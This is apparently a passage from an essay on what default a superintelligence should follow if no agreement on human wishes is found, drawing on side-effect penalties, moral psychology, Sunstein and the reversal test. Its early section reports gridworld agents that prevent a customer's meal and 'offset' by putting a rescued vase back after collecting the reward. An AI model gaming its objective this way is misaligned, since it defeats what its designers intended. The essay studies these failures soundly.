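The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one test world, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and touching the sushi didn't get it there any faster. Agents with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt anyway. Once the customer had eaten it, the world could never return to its starting state, so these agents had a reason to prevent the meal.

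The second baseline is inaction, meaning the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing from the start. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But in another test, a vase was moving towards the end of a belt, where it would fall and break, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

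The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each action counts only once, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue later. To catch delayed damage, the method also compares how events would unfold if the agent did nothing from then on. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole but is predicted to break.

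The measure of distance mattered too. If *d* only records whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline and *S* is the set of all possible states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In one test, pushing a box into a corner ruled out more future states than pushing it to one side, so the penalty was larger. With the stepwise baseline, this measure avoided all three problems: stopping the customer's meal, undoing the rescue, and treating large and small damage alike. Krakovna and colleagues didn't present it as a complete solution,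 and the grids were far simpler than anything a superintelligence would face.

The same incentives would be alarming on a larger scale. A superintelligence that tried to preserve the starting state might stop people from making irreversible changes to their own lives. One that tried to match how the world would have been without it might cure a patient and later have a reason to let the disease return. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but it compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing is harmless by definition. In the example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI that has taken over a car on a highway could let go of the wheel without any penalty.

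Suppose a system starts treating a hundred people who would otherwise die within a month. It keeps them alive for two years, then stops, and they all die. How much harm the stop seems to do depends entirely on the comparison:

| Stopping, compared with | What happens to the patients on that baseline | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | They are ill but alive | 100 deaths |
| Inaction from the start | They died almost two years ago | No extra deaths, and nearly 200 years of life gained |
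| Inaction from now on | They die when treatment stops | No difference |
| Continued treatment | They stay alive | 100 deaths |

All four rows describe the same hundred people and the same facts. An engineer who wants to stop the agent from undoing its rescues has a good reason to use the third comparison in training. But when treatment stops, the patients can still object that the system could have continued it. That objection relies on the comparison in the last row, as does the objection that inaction leaves preventable suffering in place.

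### How the baseline affects people's judgements

Experiments suggest that people's views about harm also shift with the baseline. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

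A second group got the same choice, worded differently. Under one option, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain option. People asked about lives saved took everyone's death as the starting point and saw the 200 as a gain, while those asked about deaths saw the 400 as a loss.

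Critics of the distinction between doing and allowing harm have used this result to argue that the distinction rests on the same shift. They say people call an outcome "doing harm" when they see it as a loss, and "allowing harm" when they see it as a gain that someone didn't receive. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. She imagines driving five healthy people to get protection from a plague of poisonous snakes while another healthy person blocks the road. Running that person over to save the five still seems wrong, so whether people see an outcome as a loss or a missed gain can't be the whole explanation.

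In experiments, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral opinion of an act affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing. If the same happens with a superintelligence, people may call its inaction killing because they already think it wrong, or letting nature take its course because they already approve. Neither description would then be independent evidence about whether the designers chose well.

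Camilla Colombo defends the distinction between causing a harm and leaving it alone as a useful rule of thumb for spotting who is especially responsible for the harm. She thinks it is reliable in ordinary cases but less so in strange or poorly described ones. People learned to use the rule in cases very different from that of a machine that could save millions of people while sacrificing almost nothing, but holds back because its designers told it to.

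## Who may choose the default

Somebody has to write the instruction that makes a superintelligence hold back. It will probably be a small team, and most of the people who live with the result will have had no say. Yudkowsky designed CEV to address this problem by drawing on everyone's wishes, but the fallback applies only when those wishes have produced no answer.

Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he admits that their choices will make a huge difference. Even if they base the AI on the whole of humanity, they have to choose how to do it. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes. Leaving humanity alone would also be the programmers' decision.

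### The judgement inside each fallback

Each fallback contains a judgement that the people affected have not reviewed:

- Stopping assumes that the world may acceptably go on without the system's help until someone tries again.
- Abstaining assumes that an agent able to prevent a disaster may stay in place and let it happen.
- Minimal intervention assumes that the harms on its list justify overriding people who object, and that other harms don't.
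- Bargaining assumes that what each party gets without a deal is a fair place to start.

A designer may have excellent reasons for any of these judgements, but she can't say that she made none.

The Arbital reader who imagined becoming dictator of the world overnight expected justified objections both to sharing everything equally and to doing nothing. In the same comment, the reader describes five views on whose wishes an AI should count. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes can plausibly be extrapolated. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their present influence. Dennis would include every human who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include the people who would have existed in future generations. The reader doesn't think any of these is the obvious choice.

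Doing nothing comes closest to Carol's rule, because it leaves influence where it is now. That may prevent conflict. The reader points out that equal weighting would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, giving them a reason to fight it. But if powerful people accept a rule, that may be because it favors them.

The designers also differ from someone who wakes up as dictator, because they set out to build the machine. They can reply that they built it only to carry out shared wishes and never claimed any wider authority. This is a good reason to switch it off but a weaker reason to leave it running, since the power they disclaim would then still exist.

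### Treating the present as neutral

Sunstein's objection to "status quo neutrality" goes back to his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Bernstein (2003) writes in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* that Sunstein thought that era's judges erred mainly by treating the market, as the common law had shaped it, as part of nature. They measured government action against that baseline, so they saw laws that redistributed wealth as interference and didn't see the existing distribution as a result of policy.

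But property rules are laws too. A baker who works sixteen hours a day to avoid going hungry does so partly because the police will arrest him for taking bread. Sunstein extended the argument to constitutional law in general in *The Partial Constitution* (1993).

Bernstein disputes this history, arguing that the judges did not think the common law was part of nature or try to preserve a "natural" distribution of wealth. He also denies that the Court later changed course because it had noticed a mistake about baselines. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his own article was not legal history and called Bernstein's article an extremely valuable addition, though he thought its picture incomplete. If Bernstein is right, Sunstein loses his best example of people mistaking a choice for a fact of nature, but his point about baselines is unaffected because it doesn't depend on what judges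 believed in 1905.

A family that can't afford a medicine goes without it partly because of laws that shape patents, wages and land ownership. A superintelligence that abstains leaves existing laws in force, including those that determine who owns it. Its designers may think it right to leave the laws alone, but they need a reason for that, just as they would for changing them.

Part of Sunstein's argument doesn't apply to the designers of a superintelligence. A government is responsible for the distribution of property because it wrote and enforces the rules behind it. The designers didn't write those rules, and laws didn't create ageing. But the designers are responsible for the fallback they choose, and for whatever a different fallback would have changed.

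### A test for bias towards the present

People often prefer an option because it is the one they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose between six combinations of reliability and price, one of them labelled as the status quo. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord accept that a single study may have other explanations, but they think the evidence as a whole suggests a widespread bias.

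Their test for it applies to anything that can go up or down by degrees. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, ask whether a decrease would be good. Someone who rejects both is claiming that, for small changes *ε* around the present level *x*<sub>0</sub>,

$$G(x_0+\varepsilon) < G(x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad G(x_0-\varepsilon) < G(x_0)$$

where *G* measures how good the overall consequences are. The present level would have to sit exactly on a peak, which would be a coincidence unless something had put it there. Bostrom and Ord therefore think that anyone who makes this claim owes an explanation, and that we should suspect bias if none is forthcoming.

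If designers leave ageing alone because they think longer lives would be bad for society, but they wouldn't want the superintelligence to make lives shorter either, they have to explain why people now live for just the right length of time. Bostrom and Ord complain that the US President's Council on Bioethics raised this question in a report and then dropped it. The council worried about much longer lives and didn't want shorter ones, but it also denied that the present average was ideal.

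There are good answers to the test. The burden of changing course can outweigh the gains, as it might if the United States switched to metric units. A change can also be too risky, if the possible gains are small and the possible losses large. Risk is the natural answer for a superintelligence, because designers may agree that longer lives would be better but still fear what else a system without an agreed goal would do. The test is also less decisive for very large changes, such as raising life expectancy to 1,400 years, the figure in Bostrom's model of when to launch a superintelligence. A wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak, beyond which further change makes things worse.

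The reversal test can't settle how much a machine should intervene, because a machine can't intervene less than not at all. The best amount of something can also be zero without any coincidence, as with poison in tea. So the test counts against people who defend inaction on the grounds that the present state of the world is good, but not against those who just don't want a machine to have that much power over them. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of answering it.

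### The best case for leaving things as they are

Sunstein himself supplies much of the case for using the present as the default. In a passage that Bennett quotes, he defends protecting existing property because it gives people stability, lets them plan and invest, and makes them less dependent on the whims of the state. A superintelligence able to rearrange anything would threaten all of these benefits. A couple who had saved for thirty years to buy a farm would lose it once the system found a better use for the land.

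Bennett adds that weighing each change separately may not protect people's security, because changes that each look worthwhile could together leave nobody able to rely on anything. A system that made thousands of small improvements a day could cause this quickly.

Even with no agreed standard, the present arrangement has an advantage over others because people have already built their lives around it. Keeping it also leaves them free to change things later. These advantages meet Sunstein's demand for a reason without assuming that the present is fair.

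The argument is strongest for property, borders and customs, because people make plans that depend on them. It is weakest for the people who are worst off now. A starving child has no plans that depend on the famine continuing. Delay can also do permanent harm, since people may die before a decision is made, whereas a tax code can still be amended next year.

It also isn't clear that the argument supports abstaining. Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean either the present level of something, such as how long people live, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. They separate the two with a story in which a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a safe, permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would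 add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

They suggest the same test for ageing. If pollution were about to shorten lives, people would probably want to slow ageing to compensate. If the pollution later cleared, they wouldn't take up heavy smoking to stop themselves living longer.

The two meanings require different actions from a superintelligence as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose a new plague appears after the search for agreement has failed. If the system preserves the course of events without intervention, the plague spreads. To preserve people's present conditions, it would have to stop the plague. The couple with the farm need their present conditions to last, because they can't use their savings if the plague kills them. Someone who defends the present for the sake of people's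 plans therefore has a reason to prefer a system that guards against sudden disasters to one that lets anything happen.

### Asking people to choose the fallback

Designers who don't want to choose the fallback for everyone could leave that choice to extrapolated humanity too. The system would first look for shared wishes about its goal. If it found none, it would look for a shared wish about what to do in that case, and follow it. If people disagreed about the fallback too, the system could ask how they would want to choose one, but they might also disagree about that.

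More questions give people more chances to agree. If each question independently had a 50% chance of producing agreement, three questions would leave a one-in-eight chance of finding none. That chance is higher if the answers are correlated, and they probably are, since people who are split over whether to treat ageing will probably also be split over a fallback that leaves it untreated. However many questions there are, the designers themselves still have to write a rule for what happens if the last one produces no agreement.

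None of this helps after a total failure, because people who agree on nothing don't agree on a fallback either. Agreement on a fallback would mean the failure wasn't total, so a system should ask about fallbacks explicitly before it reports that people agree on nothing.

Yudkowsky accepts that the process needs a starting point, because "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He illustrates this with an invented word, "flongy." You can't ask what you would mean by "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would first need to know what it meant. But with a word you already partly understand, such as "wisdom," you can ask what you would mean by it if you knew more, and then use the answer in another round. Repeating this may give an answer that no longer changes.

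There can be more than one stable answer. Suppose five people are choosing how to make decisions, and four of them favour majority rule. If they start with majority rule, they keep it. If they start with a rule that every change must be unanimous, the fifth person can block the switch to majority rule. Each rule survives by its own standard, so the group ends up with whichever one it started with.

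Yudkowsky saw that coherent extrapolated volition could reach any of several stable results, and he didn't mind which one as long as people ended up in a good place to live. That is reasonable if all the stable results are good, but designers can't assume they are when the search for agreement in human wishes has failed.

Yudkowsky suggests excluding self-serving advice by deleting people's own names from any advice they give him. Dennis, his example of a man who thinks he should own the world, would then have to recommend a general policy instead. The same rule would exclude a fallback that named its designers as rulers, but it would allow one that left all property with its present owners, which favours the rich without naming anyone.

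The designers can't avoid making the final choice, but that doesn't make all choices equally bad. Arbital considers a designer who reasons that everything she does is selfish because it originates in her, so she might as well declare herself "God-Emperor of the Universe". Arbital replies that she can still ask which option would make her least of a jerk. A fallback she could defend to the people it hurts is better than one she could defend only to her friends.

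### Is a fallback easier to agree on than a goal?

Arbital compares CEV to a method for settling a scientific dispute. Millikan thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams, while Nannikan thinks it is a million times lighter. Each would object to programming an AI with the other's figure or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10<sup>−31</sup> grams. But they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence.

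The comparison works less well for a fallback. Millikan and Nannikan can each expect the evidence to prove them right, but the effects of many fallbacks are easy to predict. If the fallback is for the superintelligence to stop, people who want ageing left alone and people who want it treated can both see that the first group will get what it wants.

People with different first choices may share a second one. Suppose humanity consists of three equal camps, each with its own goal for the superintelligence. Each camp assigns a value of 10 to its own goal, −5 to either of the others, and 0 to the superintelligence stopping. Each goal is the first choice of only a third of people, but all three camps agree on stopping as the fallback because they prefer it to another camp's goal.

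Now suppose members of the third camp are seriously ill, so that stopping is worth −8 to them and they would rather live under either rival goal. Support for stopping as a second choice falls to two thirds, which is too low if the designers require four fifths. Fear of a rival developer's launch could have the same effect.

People are probably more likely to agree on a fallback than on a goal, since there are fewer options and they can compromise on a second choice. But the worse the present is for some people, the less likely they are to agree to inaction. Designers would do better to seek agreement on the fallback before they run the search for shared wishes, when fewer people know whether they would gain or lose from it.

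### Ways of reviewing the choice

States could agree on the fallback in advance, much as the major powers would settle the guardian's duties in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. If states don't trust AI enough for this, Neyman suggests a more conventional treaty to build more powerful systems gradually and inspect one another's work.

One of his readers doubts that AI would help much. The reader thinks states could already make very strong commitments, for example by threatening to retaliate against anyone who broke them, but don't because they don't know what they want to commit to. The reader also notes that powerful parties have rarely let impartial judges decide for them, even though such judges exist.

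A treaty between major powers leaves out small countries and people whose governments don't represent them. It also leaves out later generations, which is Neyman's objection to his imaginary treaty of 1700 that gave away the galaxy.

Neyman's 2025 plan is still only a proposal. There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that such agreements can bind AI developers. Anthropic's six-week training delay was voluntary and hard for outsiders to verify, so it is weak evidence of whether states could enforce a rule on one another when one of them badly wanted to break it.

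Public deliberation would include more people, and it might find agreement where extrapolation had not. Suppose 85% of people today would choose to stop, but their extrapolated selves are evenly split. Yudkowsky gives people's present decisions some weight, though less when their extrapolated selves would be horrified by the result. He also wants direct voting to take over once people know enough to vote for what they really want. If half of the extrapolated selves would be horrified whatever happened, present opinion may be the best guide left, and it is certainly a better one than the opinion of a few engineers.

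A public vote on a superintelligence's fallback would still leave out young children and remote tribes, whom CEV includes. No one has held such a vote, and surveys about today's AI systems would be weak evidence of the result, because respondents have never had to choose between a cure for ageing and a machine with power over everyone.

An expiry date would force people to review the fallback, but the designers would also have to specify what happens if people still disagree on that date. If the fallback continues by default, it will last forever unless people eventually agree to replace it. The alternative is to let it end on schedule, perhaps with nothing to replace it. With a five-year expiry date, about 316 million people would die before they could take part in the review, at the 2025 death rate.

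Amendment rules let people correct a mistake sooner. In the earlier example of five major powers, requiring only four of them to agree would raise the chance of a needed correction from 33% to 74%. But harmful changes would become easier too. If each power had a 30% chance of supporting one, the chance that it passes would rise from 0.2% to about 3%. Either rule leaves out anyone without a vote. Neyman suggests dividing the guardian into separate systems, one to decide what to do, another to check that the decision is within the rules, and a third to act. This would limit the damage from a bad decision, but it wouldn't help if the mistake were in the rules themselves.

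Designers could also choose whichever default is easiest to reverse. Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to explain why CEV starts from everyone's wishes together instead of granting each person's wishes separately. People acting together could later decide to give each person the final say over their own wishes, but after that nobody could impose a common rule again. The same reasoning usually favours stopping over launching.

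A default can be reversible for the designers and irreversible for other people. If the default is to withhold treatment for ageing, the designers can change it later, but that won't help people who have died waiting. Anyone offered the treatment could still give it up. A default can also become irreversible over time. No later rule can recall every copy of the open-weight models of 2026, for example, because anyone was free to download them.

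None of these methods gives animals a say. Arbital offers several reasons for leaving them out of CEV. People may be wrong to think that animals matter morally, and the animals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible, such as a wish to rule over other suffering animals. Animals also don't sponsor the project and can't get angry about being left out. That last reason concerns power rather than what animals deserve. Future people can't protest either, though living people can imagine being in their place.

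Designers could appoint trustees to speak for both groups, but they would have to decide whom to appoint and how much weight to give them. Yudkowsky would leave such questions to extrapolated humanity, which could, for example, vote to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. If the search for agreement fails, there may be no next round, and an exclusion he meant to be provisional would last as long as the fallback.
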